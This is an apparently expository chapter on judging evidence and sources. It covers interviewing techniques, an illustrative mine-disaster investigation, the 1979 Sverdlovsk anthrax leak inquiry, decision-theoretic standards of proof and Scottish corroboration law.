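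In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees each question one mock suspect. Half had been trained to ask about the evidence before revealing it, and the rest questioned the suspect in their own way. The trained interviewers judged guilt or innocence correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the untrained. Trained interviewers were nearly 6 times as likely to judge that a suspect was lying when the suspect was in fact lying as when the suspect was truthful, compared with about 1.3 times for the untrained. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, especially with trained interviewers.

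Training may have taught them more than when to produce a document, so timing may not explain the whole difference. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it early. It also found signs that small studies had inflated some of the effects. Brennen and Magnussen still consider this approach the best-supported way for a person to detect lies, partly because it produces a contradiction that other people can inspect.

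Innocent people contradict the evidence too, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further. The spokesman may be repeating what his manager told him, and the log may be wrong. The journalist needs to check the log before using it, and she should never bluff with a document she doesn't have. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* reviews research linking fabricated evidence to false confessions.

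When the observer returns to the supervisor with a contradiction, she does best to state it plainly: "The log shows seven arrivals, but you told me three. Can you explain the difference?" Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014), in *Accusatorial and information-gathering interrogation methods*, found that accusatory questioning produced more true confessions than direct questioning, but also more false ones. False admissions have to be rare for the supervisor's admission to be useful evidence.

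Whatever the informant answers, the observer keeps his first version. If he now says seven, he may have got the number from her, so his new answer adds nothing to the log. If he offers an explanation, she treats it as a new claim and looks for support for it elsewhere. The analysts who explained away the wall at Curveball's site did not do this.

### A comparison grid for the mine

After the interviews, the journalist can make a table with a row for each claim, a column for each informant, and a last column for records. One informant in this example is a widow who lives beside the crematorium.

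| Claim | Doctor | Supervisor | Engineer | Widow | Company | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bodies reached the hospital | Asserts | Could not know | Could not know | Could not know | Denies | Ambulance log shows seven |
| A truck took other bodies straight to the crematorium | Could not know | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts | Denies | Register missing |
| More than ten men died | Could not know | Asserts | Asserts | Could not know | Denies | None found |
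| The owner ordered the men into that section | Could not know | Asserts | Silent | Could not know | Denies | None found |
| The company had a written warning about the roof | Could not know | Silent | Asserts | Could not know | Denies | None found |

In the first row, each account has one informant behind it, so counting informants can't decide between them. The log resolves the disagreement, as long as nobody at the company could have altered it and the doctor can confirm that all seven men had been crushed. In that case, it also shows that the company's total of three deaths is wrong.

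The doctor told the journalist that more than ten people had died, but is entered in the grid as "could not know" because the doctor saw only the hospital's dead and got the larger number from other people. Entering "asserts" would have made the row appear to have a third witness. This distinction is easiest to establish during the interview, when the interviewer can ask after each claim whether the person saw it, worked it out or heard it.

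Three people saw the truck. The supervisor says it left at four, the engineer says half past, and the widow remembers only that it arrived before dawn. Honest people who saw the same truck on a terrible night would probably differ about this much, so the journalist words the row loosely enough to cover all three accounts and keeps the times in her notes. Honest error would be a less likely explanation if one of them said the truck drove away from the crematorium and towards the hospital.

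None of the three has said how many bodies it carried, so that is the next thing to ask. Seven are at the hospital and four more would make eleven, so the answer would test the third row without relying on anyone's estimate of the total.

The engineer's silence about the order is stronger evidence than the supervisor's silence about the warning. The supervisor says the owner gave the order at a meeting the engineer attended. Because she is angry with the owner and has accused him of much else, her silence counts heavily against the supervisor's story, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 on the earlier figures for her accusations. That story also shifts blame away from the supervisor. His silence about the warning means little, because admitting he knew of it would mean admitting he sent men under a roof he knew to be dangerous. Neither silence means anything unless the journalist asked about the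 matter, which is another reason to fix the questions in advance.

She should also read down each column. An informant who asserts something in every row, including about events where they weren't present, is probably repeating what others told them. She shouldn't add up the cells, because in one column "asserts" means an admission that could send the supervisor to prison, and in the next it means an accusation by an angry former employee.

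### Protecting the people who talk

If the company got hold of the grid, it would learn who had talked and what each person had said. The journalist can label the columns with letters and keep the names separately, but the contents may still identify people. For example, if only three people heard the owner give his order, anyone who reads the fourth row could work out who they were.

The same thing can happen when she takes a contradiction back to the company. Before she uses a detail, she should count the people who could have known it. If very few could have, she can look for a document or another witness to base the question on, or not ask it. Calling at every house in the street on the first visit hides which family talked, but she then has to visit every house again whenever she needs to go back to one family.

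An interview can hurt an informant even if nobody finds out about it. The interviewing experiments described above used people who had eaten lunch or run an errand, and did not test how a widow is affected by describing the night of her husband's death and then sketching the crematorium yard. The journalist has much less reason to test the widow than to test the spokesman, and should ask her only for what nobody else can supply. The journalist can tell her beforehand what the questions will cover and let her stop at any point. The widow may want company, which conflicts with questioning informants alone, so a friend who saw nothing that night is the better companion. Holding back evidence until the end of the interview is also wrong in some cases, such as when the hospital's records show that her husband arrived alive.

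Anonymity keeps people safer but makes their statements harder to check. Readers can't investigate an unnamed supervisor's motives or question him. Anonymity also makes his admission weaker evidence, since it was credible mainly because it could harm him. Suppose a promise of anonymity raises his chance of making the admission from 20% to 50% if it is true, and from 1% to 5% if it is false. He is much more likely to talk, but the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 10.

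The journalist can make up for some of the lost checks by telling an editor the informant's name, or by having a second reporter interview him without seeing her notes. She may not need to quote anyone about the seven bodies at the hospital, because she can publish what the ambulance log shows.

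## The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk in 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. The figure comes from the study that settled how they died, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by inhaling the bacterium's spores.

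Soviet officials attributed the deaths to contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies blamed spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city. If the agencies were right, the Soviet Union was probably breaking a 1972 treaty against biological weapons. Nobody disputed the outbreak itself for long, so the argument was about its cause. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the Soviet explanation plausible for most of the 1980s and then led the study that disproved it.

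### Second-hand reports and a professor who noticed nothing

In October 1979 US intelligence agencies recorded an émigré's story that an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk had killed 40 to 60 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that the CIA thought the evidence too weak to support the story. In January 1980 a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt published an anonymous account of an explosion, a cloud of bacteria and about a thousand deaths. The anonymous writer said that the rumours had gradually become more detailed.

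A month later the German tabloid Bild ran much the same story, citing "a Western intelligence agency". The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency then circulated translations of Bild's articles as support for its own suspicions. If the agency Bild cited had relied on the same émigrés, the two reports had a common source, and the articles only repeated evidence that American analysts already had.

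One of the CIA's informants was a doctor who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and later emigrated to Israel. He believed the victims had inhaled the spores. But he had not treated any of them and relied on friends in the city's medical community, as Meselson recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Two dentists also passed on what doctors had told them. Other informants reported a gas explosion or an accident at a chemical factory.

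The émigrés had little left to fear from the Soviet authorities and may have wanted to be useful to their new countries. Their friends had more to lose, and could describe symptoms and deaths but not what had happened inside a closed military compound. An intelligence officer who rated the source and the story separately could have trusted the doctor and still doubted what the doctor had heard.

The agencies also went back to their satellite images from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. This evidence did not depend on the émigrés. But officials might also put up roadblocks and disinfect an area to stop people eating infected meat, so the images supported a leak mainly because of where the trucks were.

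Early in 1980 the CIA asked Meselson to review the evidence. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, he believed he saw everything the agency's own specialist saw, including reports from human sources. He doubted there had been a leak, and became more doubtful after hearing from Donald Ellis, an American physicist who had worked in Sverdlovsk on a scientific exchange. Ellis, who had no obvious reason to protect either government, had noticed nothing unusual, although he drove his children to school past the police.

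Ellis's account should have made little difference. Dozens of people had died in the city whether the cause was meat or a leak, so he had missed the outbreak in either case. His account was evidence only against the most dramatic versions, which put the deaths at a thousand. He had also arrived in mid-April, and according to figures Soviet doctors later gave, 74 of the 96 patients had been admitted to hospital by April 15.

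### The Soviet account

In March 1980 the Soviet government told the US embassy that people had caught intestinal anthrax from meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. An article in a Soviet medical journal that May gave no number of patients and did not mention any deaths.

In August 1986, after years of requests, Meselson questioned four doctors in Moscow who had worked on the outbreak. His notes, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), list them as Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had directed the response; Vladimir Nikiforov, who had set up the treatment unit; Olga Yampolskaya, Nikiforov's assistant; and Ivan Bezdenezhnykh, an epidemiologist. In April 1988, Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third doctor presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

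They said that a plant southeast of the city had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal, which private owners fed to their animals. The animals caught anthrax, and some owners slaughtered them and sold the meat illegally. Of the 96 people infected, by this account, 79 had the intestinal form, and 64 of those died. The other 17 had skin infections and survived. Laboratory tests, they said, had matched the bacteria in the bone meal, the meat and the patients. Nikiforov showed autopsy photographs, some showing bleeding in the intestines.

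These men had treated the patients or investigated the cases, so they were better placed than any émigré to know how people had died. They also worked for a state accused of breaking a treaty. When Meselson's side asked what the military facility did, Burgasov referred the question to the Defence Ministry.

The doctors acknowledged 64 deaths, a negligent factory and poor veterinary inspection. These admissions resembled statements against interest, but they would have done the Soviet government much less harm than an admission that its weapons programme had killed people.

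### Why Meselson believed it might be true

In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), Meselson called the Soviet account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. He added that continued Soviet cooperation might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. At 94, he told Statecraft that he had only reported what the Russians said and had no strong belief either way. The article is better evidence of what he thought in 1988 than this recollection, because he wrote it before he knew the cause of the outbreak.

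His best reason was the timing. According to textbooks, people fell ill within about a week of inhaling anthrax, but new cases had appeared for six weeks. Contaminated meat kept in refrigerators could have gone on infecting people after a cloud had blown away. If everyone fell ill within a week, a single cloud on April 2 could have accounted for only about 35 of the 96 patients, those admitted by April 9. American analysts also accepted the one-week limit and supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals the cloud had infected.

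The assumed limit on the incubation period was wrong. The usual estimate for people came from very limited data, and experiments on monkeys, some published in the 1950s, had found incubation periods of up to about 90 days. Meselson's inference was reasonable given the textbooks, but it depended almost entirely on one number that he could have checked further.

Meselson was also right to discount the émigrés. The biologist Joshua Lederberg, who visited Moscow that October with a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, reached a similar view. In a memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance with the BW Disarmament* (1986), he called the émigré testimony mostly hearsay and the Soviet account "very likely to be true". Both men had reason to be cautious about American claims, because the Reagan administration had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called yellow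 rain in Southeast Asia, and investigations involving Meselson had undermined that charge.

The region's history of livestock anthrax, with 156 known animal outbreaks between 1949 and 1978, was also weaker evidence for the tainted meat explanation than it looked. Infected sheep were to be expected around Sverdlovsk, but 64 deaths from eating them would have been more than twice the toll of the largest earlier outbreak of intestinal anthrax, which killed 27 people. By an American estimate from Soviet data, the whole Soviet Union normally had only about 17 human intestinal cases a year.

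The people who supplied the autopsy photographs could choose which ones to show. The photographs also did little to distinguish the two explanations, because anthrax bacteria spread through the blood and can damage the intestines however they entered the body. In his own notes from 1986, Meselson mentioned blackened lymph nodes around the lungs as well as the intestines.

The doctors had also conceded that no two patients lived in the same household, which was awkward for them. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (1988), David Einsel, a senior US intelligence officer, argued that this pattern fitted an accident at work far better than infected meat, as did the fact that most patients were men and almost none were children.

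A rough calculation illustrates his point. The Soviet doctors thought that hundreds or even a few thousand people had eaten the meat. If 2,000 people ate it and 80 fell ill, the risk was 4%. If each patient had shared the meat with two relatives who ran the same risk, the chance that all 160 relatives stayed well would be 0.96 to the power of 160, or about 0.15%. The doctors explained that families saved scarce meat for the adult doing the heaviest work. Some families surely did, but nearly all the affected families would have had to do so to explain why no relatives fell ill.

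Einsel was right about the cause, but the American account attached to his memo got many details wrong. It described total military control of the response and possibly a thousand or more cases. Meselson and colleagues later found that civilian commissions had run the response and that the military had taken little or no part in the medical measures.

### Local doctors and the president

By 1990 Soviet newspapers could print more. Zenova (1990), in *Military Secret*, interviewed doctors who had worked at the first hospital to receive many of the victims. An anesthesiologist described patients who arrived diagnosed with pneumonia and soon died on respirators. Another doctor, identified only by initials, had compared patients' locations with a chart of wind directions and seen that the patients came from one area. When doctors asked questions, officials politely told them it would be better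 to keep quiet.

The two doctors were good first-hand sources on how patients died, but poor sources on what a military laboratory could make. The anesthesiologist had concluded that genetic engineers had designed a germ to strike people of fighting age. The other doctor suspected anthrax mixed with plague.

Zenova also examined the military's denial. Colonel Kharechko, who headed the facility, had told a local paper that the facility had never had "any explosions of any sort". Zenova pointed out that his statement did not rule out a release through the ventilation, and that, according to the same article, the facility filtered its discharges into the air.

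Boris Yeltsin, who became president of Russia in 1991, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted to him that military work was the cause. His statement was hearsay, but the KGB could have known the cause.

Yeltsin's statement embarrassed the army and raised the question of why he had kept quiet for so long. It also helped him, as a new president, distance himself from the Soviet Union and win Western trust. He gave no further details, and the chairman of his committee on biological disarmament soon expressed doubt that the facility was responsible. Someone who already distrusted the Soviet account would find the admission convincing, but an observer still needed evidence that did not come through the KGB.

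### The tissue that two pathologists kept

The KGB had confiscated hospital and public health records of the outbreak, but Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, pathologists who had taken part in the autopsies, still had organs and tissue samples from 42 victims. By the time Meselson brought a team to the city in June 1992, they had concluded that these victims had inhaled the spores. Two members of the team, Yampolskaya and the American pathologist David Walker, re-examined the material with Abramova and Grinberg.

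Meselson reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993) that all 42 victims had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, but only nine had it in the lymph nodes of the gut. Lymph nodes drain the tissue near them, so bacteria that enter through the lungs should reach the chest nodes first. Thirty-nine victims also had bleeding in the intestines themselves, consistent with Nikiforov's photographs. The four researchers argued that the blood had carried most or all of the intestinal infection from the chest.

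They acknowledged that nobody had a comparable set of autopsies from confirmed intestinal cases. Even so, their evidence was much stronger than the photographs, because they could examine the same organs in every case rather than a selection. Yampolskaya's co-authorship also made the study somewhat more credible, because she had been one of the four doctors who gave Meselson the meat account in 1986 and was now contradicting it.

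The tissue showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, but not where the spores had come from. People can also inhale anthrax spores from contaminated hides or wool.

### What the families knew

To find the source, the team needed to know where the victims had been. Larisa Mishustina, a member of the Russian parliament, gave them a list of 68 people who had died, with their addresses. The government had compiled it from KGB records to compensate the families. The KGB had a reason to undercount the deaths, so the team compared the list with other evidence. In the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, 61 grave markers had names that were on the list, and five were illegible or had no name. Hospital lists recorded 48 deaths, and 46 of those names were on the government's list. That list probably included most or all of the dead.

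Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist married to Meselson, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list and with nine survivors or their relatives. She and her colleagues went door to door. Meselson told The Scientist, for its article *Matthew Meselson*, that almost everybody invited them in and "everybody gave them tea and cake".

The families had some interest in the team's conclusions, since Russia had just promised better pensions to relatives of the dead. By 1992 many had presumably also read that the army was to blame. But the team most needed to know where each patient had worked or spent the day in early April 1979. No family stood to gain by naming one workplace rather than another, and a widow would know the answer even if she knew nothing about anthrax.

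The most useful answers concerned five men who had lived and worked well away from the other victims. Their relatives and friends said that all five had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. One family's diary showed that the classes began at 8:30 on Monday, April 2. The men went home every evening, so if they had inhaled the spores at or near the base, they did so during the day that week.

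The interviews established where people had been and supplied a date. They could not show that a cloud had passed, because airborne anthrax spores are invisible. A bereaved man who said that the army had killed his wife might well have been right, but he was repeating an inference or a rumour.

### The map and the wind

Meselson and colleagues had home and work addresses for 66 patients, including some survivors. They marked each patient's probable daytime location in the week of April 2, placing the reservists at the base, most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

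Three of the other nine lived in the strip, and the published map places them at home, which brings the total to 60. This makes the fit look a little better than it was, because they were moved only after the first rule had missed them, but 57 out of 66 is already striking. Three of the remaining six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them into the strip.

The meat account could explain part of this pattern. The Soviet doctors had said that a ceramics factory in the south of the city sold infected meat to its workers, and 18 of the patients worked there. But at least 39 others in the strip were not factory workers, including people at a military base who had no obvious reason to buy from the same seller.

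The team then obtained weather records from the city's airport, where staff had reported the wind every three hours. The human and animal cases lay along a line running north-northwest to south-southeast. Between the first reserve class and the first recorded illness on April 4, the wind blew along that line only on Monday, April 2, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the reports showed wind from that direction. The diary, an independent source, pointed to the same day.

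The same line continued into the countryside, where anthrax had struck livestock in six villages. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 km from Compound 19, and a wind of 5 metres per second would have carried spores there in under three hours. A veterinary report recorded the loss of seven sheep and a cow in Abramovo, starting with two sheep on April 5. The owners of six of the sheep confirmed their losses to the team and said nobody in the village had caught the disease.

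The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came a day after the first person fell ill. If people had caught anthrax from infected animals, the animals should have fallen ill first. However, records also mention a sheep slaughtered on March 28 and another that died on April 3. The team found no diagnosis for either, so an earlier natural case is possible.

Burgasov, who had presented the meat account, gave the team some of the documents on livestock. In 1980, Meselson had looked up the villages named in a Soviet veterinary journal, noticed that four lay in a straight line, and guessed that they were on a highway. He needed the victims' locations and the wind records to explain the line.

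Sceptics objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have made far more people ill nearby than farther away. The team answered that a cloud widens as it travels. They calculated that between 0.3 and 3 km downwind, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell to a fortieth, but the total dose across its width fell only to a quarter because the cloud covered more ground. They also didn't know exactly where people in the two compounds had been that day.

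No single interview could have revealed that the victims' locations lined up with the wind. The families could not have faked the match either, because dozens of households would have had to place their relatives along a line that fit a wind record none of them had seen. But their accounts were needed to map the victims, since a map without them would have shown mostly home addresses and missed much of the pattern. The tissue samples were needed too, because without them someone could still have argued that the victims had eaten meat sold along one road. Together, the interviews, wind record and tissue showed that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on April 2 and that people downwind had inhaled them.

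### What stayed unproved

The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that Meselson called the 1994 result "definitive proof". The result proved where the spores had come from, but according to the study, the compound's activities and the cause of the release were still unknown.

Nor did anybody establish how much had escaped. The team's lower estimate started from a workshop in the ceramics factory where about 2% of the workers had died. They took 8,000 spores as the dose that kills half the people who inhale it, and used experiments on monkeys to estimate how quickly the risk falls with smaller doses. In a bell curve, the lowest 2% lie about 2.05 standard deviations below the middle, and the monkey data put 0.7 of a standard deviation in each tenfold change of dose. The dose *d* that would kill 2% is then

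$$\log_{10} d = \log_{10} 8000 - \frac{2.05}{0.7} \approx 0.97$$

which is about nine spores. For workers nearly 3 km away to inhale that many, about 4 billion would have had to escape. Different monkey data and assumptions gave a figure 150 times as high. By weight, the range ran from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

The American estimate of 1986 had been up to 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times Meselson's figure. The difference matters because a gram could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed, while kilograms would suggest weapons production. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme who defected, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. His testimony is a good reason to doubt that the work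 was defensive, but it does not show how much anthrax escaped that Monday.

The usual explanation for the release is a missing filter. Aktuálně.cz's *Vzkaz, který nikdo nepřečetl*, a Czech account, says that a technician removed a clogged filter on Friday, March 30, and left a note, but an officer failed to record the removal in the log and the next shift started the machinery on Monday without a filter. That timing would fit the date from the map. In a Russian newspaper in 1991, however, a retired general said he had heard from the KGB that someone had come in early and started work without switching on the filters. In both versions filters failed to stop the spores, but the accounts of who did what differ. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also states as fact that the filter was removed. Meselson told Statecraft that he did not know whether the filter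 story was true.

Russian officials have continued to deny the leak. In a 1998 newspaper interview, General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior defence ministry official, said that a computer analysis had favoured sabotage intended to compromise the institute. He also said that nobody had fallen ill on the base, but the government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19 and five in Compound 32. He argued that after a single release everyone would have been "finished" within two or three days, a stronger version of the mistake about incubation that had misled Meselson. Some officials still blame the meat, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

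The concealment also continues to affect survivors. Raisa Smirnova, who worked at the ceramics factory, recovered after a week in a coma. Aktuálně.cz reports that doctors told her she had anthrax, but wrote only "sepsis" on her discharge papers and had her sign a promise to keep silent for 25 years. When she later sued the defence ministry for compensation, government lawyers replied that she had no documents to prove she had had the disease.

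## How much evidence is enough

A standard of proof is the degree of support a body requires before it states a finding, and how high it should be depends on the finding's consequences. A historian would probably believe Raisa Smirnova even without documents, because she worked in the same factory as many of the other patients. If the historian is wrong about one patient, the next edition can be corrected. But if a court is wrong, somebody has to pay money they don't owe, or a sick woman goes without compensation.

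### Deriving a threshold

Suppose an observer thinks a claim is true with probability $p$. Call the loss from stating a false finding $L_{\text{false}}$ and the loss from failing to state a true one $L_{\text{miss}}$. If she states the finding, her expected loss is $(1-p)L_{\text{false}}$. If she doesn't, it is $pL_{\text{miss}}$. Stating it is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means

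$$p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}$$

Say the journalist is deciding whether to report that more than ten men died in the mine. A false story would accuse the company of hiding deaths that never happened, expose her sources for nothing and make her next story easier to dismiss. She judges this nine times as bad as missing a true story, so her threshold for publishing is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. The statements of the engineer, the supervisor and the company left her 88% confident, so she shouldn't publish yet.

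A mine inspector with the same evidence should have acted much earlier. He loses a day if the visit is wasted, but failing to visit might leave men working under a bad roof. If he thinks missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a wasted trip, his threshold is 10%, and the 20% the journalist started with was already enough. A law that requires AI developers to report incidents has to set a threshold in the same way.

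The journalist's third option is to keep asking. Suppose one more independent miner has a 60% chance of telling her that more than ten died if it is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. If he tells her so, her confidence rises to 96% and she publishes. If he doesn't, it falls to 79% and she holds the story. Counting a missed story as a loss of 1, her expected loss is 0.88 if she drops the story now and 0.57 if she hears him first. The interview is worthwhile unless the delay adds a loss greater than the difference, which is about a third of the loss from missing the story. If she were already 99.9% confident, his answer couldn't change her decision, so she would have no reason to wait for it.

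The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives his formula, which is equivalent to the one above, and an argument for treating civil and criminal cases differently. When one person sues another over an injury, one of them will bear the financial loss whatever the court decides, so the two mistakes look about equally bad and the threshold is about 50%. A criminal court, however, can decline to punish anyone, and the jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, as Günther (2026) calculates for murder in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. He argues that the threshold falls for crimes with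 lighter punishments but always stays above one half.

Tribe and other critics objected that Kaplan counted only the harm done by mistakes, when a correct conviction may be worth more or less than a correct acquittal. The formula can account for this if each loss is the difference in value between the mistake and the correct decision in the same circumstances. A harder objection to answer is that someone who calculates case by case can rationalize any decision. A court might convict a man it knows to be innocent because the benefits seem large enough, and a journalist might accept weak evidence because she thinks her story is so important.

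### The standards in use

Few bodies state their threshold as a number. Kaplan himself thought that telling jurors to convict above 99.5% would amount to telling them to accept one mistake in 200. The standards also differ in what they require of sources.

| Standard | Implied probability | What it asks of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | None stated, usually taken to be below 50% | A reliable body of information that fits other material |
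| Balance of probabilities | Above 50% | No fixed number |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | None stated, but high | No fixed number in most countries, two sources in Scotland |
| Intelligence confidence levels | None, since analysts state probability separately | Good quality and, ideally, variety |
| Two-source habit in journalism | None | Two people who know independently |

United Nations commissions of inquiry don't convict anyone, so they don't use the criminal standard of proof. According to the UN's *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, most have adopted "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe". The commission on North Korea, set up in 2013, accepted that an incident had occurred when reliable information, consistent with other material, would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that it had.

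Whichever standard they choose, investigators should try to support each piece of information with two other independent and reliable sources. One supporting source can be enough if the first source is reliable. That support can be the investigator's own observation, such as scars that fit an account of torture. Victims of sexual violence often have nobody who can corroborate their accounts. Under the guidance, investigators can then check whether the details fit what they know of the place, the alleged perpetrators and similar incidents. This is weaker corroboration, because someone who has heard about the other incidents could give a false account that fits them.

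The United Nations also accepts that a commission's standard may depend on the information it can get. If commissions made no findings without access, governments with something to hide would refuse it. Missing a true finding would then reward obstruction as well as leave the victims without an answer. This makes $L_{\text{miss}}$ larger and so lowers the threshold in the formula, even though a false finding does no less harm when a government has closed its borders.

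The name of a standard can mislead. The 2010 mission on the Israeli interception of an aid flotilla is listed as using the balance of probabilities, but its members wanted enough evidence that they all "felt sure of their conclusions", which is well above the 51% that the name implies. The commission on Darfur used a lower standard, identifying perpetrators on reasonable suspicion. This is defensible if a prosecutor will investigate before anyone goes to prison, but harder to defend if the names will be published.

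American intelligence analysts use separate scales for the probability of a judgment and the quality of the evidence behind it. An analyst who has tested a coin thoroughly can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Separating the two is sensible, but a confidence level is only as reliable as the examination of the sources behind it. Analysts had high confidence in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's biological weapons, even though it rested largely on the informant Curveball.

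Many newspapers want two sources before they print a disputed claim from people they can't name. This rule would not have stopped the Niger uranium story, because Italian and French intelligence had both relied on the same forgeries. Two sources may also support different claims. If one man tells a journalist that a truck took bodies to the crematorium and another tells her that more than ten people died, she still has only one source for each claim.

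### Corroboration in Scots law

In Scotland, the prosecution must still use evidence from at least two separate sources to prove each of two facts, that somebody committed the crime and that it was the accused. A single witness is not enough, however convincing, and neither is a confession on its own. In the High Court of Justiciary's *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (2024), one of the judges, Lady Paton, cites a warning from the manual for Scottish trial judges that two people who heard the same confession do not count as two sources for it.

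The rule is hardest to satisfy when the crime happens in private. In 1930 Samuel Moorov, a Glasgow draper, faced 21 charges of assaulting 19 women who worked for him, and most of the incidents had no witness except the woman herself. The appeal court accepted that the women could corroborate one another, even though each described a different event. This principle, now called the Moorov doctrine, applies when the incidents are close enough in time, character and circumstance to belong to a single course of conduct.

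Suppose a worker at one pit tells the journalist that the owner removed bodies in a baker's van, and a worker at another pit says the owner did the same after a separate accident. If the first story is true, the second man might have a 40% chance of mentioning a baker's van. If the first story is false and the two men have never been in contact, the chance is perhaps 1%, so the second story has a likelihood ratio of 40. If he has heard the first man's story, the 1% might be 30%, and the ratio drops to about 1.3. The doctrine therefore depends on the accounts being independent, which is a problem when the complainants worked in the same shop. It also lets one accusation strengthen another, so people deciding whether to accuse have a reason to guess what others will do. Pei and Strulovici found this problem with combined accusations.

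Judges have since relaxed the limits on similarity. According to Casemine's *Mutual Corroboration Across Long Intervals and Objective Indecency*, a 2021 decision removed the rule that only special or extraordinary circumstances could overcome a long gap between incidents, and left juries to weigh such gaps. Casemine's *No Hierarchy Bar in Mutual Corroboration* describes the court's 2025 finding that sexual conduct within a charge framed as non-sexual could also support a charge of a sexual offence.

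The court has also loosened the main rule. *Statement on the Lord Advocate's reference to the Court of Appeal*, from Scotland's prosecution service (COPFS), explains that prosecutors used to have to corroborate separate elements of some crimes, including penetration in a rape case. In October 2023, seven judges ruled that prosecutors need only corroborate the case as a whole. Distress that another person saw soon after the event could now provide that corroboration, according to Rape Crisis Scotland's *Judgment from the High Court of Justiciary Appeal Court*.

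A year later, nine judges considered statements that complainants make soon after the event. In one of the two trials behind the case, a woman crying at a bus stop had told two passers-by that she had been raped. All nine agreed that someone who hears such a statement can corroborate that the crime took place. Eight held that the listener can also corroborate who did it, reasoning that the listener is a separate source from the complainant.

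In her dissent, Lady Paton imagined a petrol station employee who runs out after an armed robbery, shouting that he recognised the robber as a local man, Peter Smith. He is honest but wrong. A customer who hears him can confirm what he shouted and how frightened he was, but only the employee saw the robber's face. The employee would have shouted the same name whether the robber was Smith or a lookalike, so his statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for distinguishing between them.

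Lord Boyd replied that complainants in sexual cases usually know the person they name, and that an identification made at once may be more reliable than one made later in court. Both points are good reasons to believe the first account, though neither provides a second person who saw the attacker. A prompt statement makes later invention less likely, but it does little to rule out an honest mistake.

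In September 2026 the High Court of Justiciary went further in *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against PK*. The accused said that his former partner had consented every time they had sex. According to Dunlop, in *The death of corroboration*, the court held that scientific evidence of penetration can by itself corroborate an account of rape. But when both sides agree that they had sex, the man's DNA is equally likely to be found whether or not the woman consented, so finding it is not evidence about consent. Dunlop, who leads Scotland's advocates, argues that the corroboration requirement is now an empty formality.

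Earlier that month the Delhi High Court had upheld a man's acquittal for rape even though a DNA test proved that he was the father of the complainant's child. The judge held that the test showed intercourse and paternity but not whether the woman had consented, according to ETV Bharat's *DNA Proof Of Paternity Does Not, By Itself, Establish Rape* (2026). The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Delhi court was deciding whether the evidence as a whole proved rape beyond reasonable doubt, while the Scottish court was deciding whether a jury could consider the case at all. A Scottish jury must still find the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

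Prosecutors, judges and victims have argued over the rule for years. Its defenders value it because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a witness, and people are bad at spotting liars. It also lets a judge stop a weak case before it reaches the jury. Lady Paton added that other countries have safeguards that Scotland lacked, such as requiring juries to be unanimous or nearly so.

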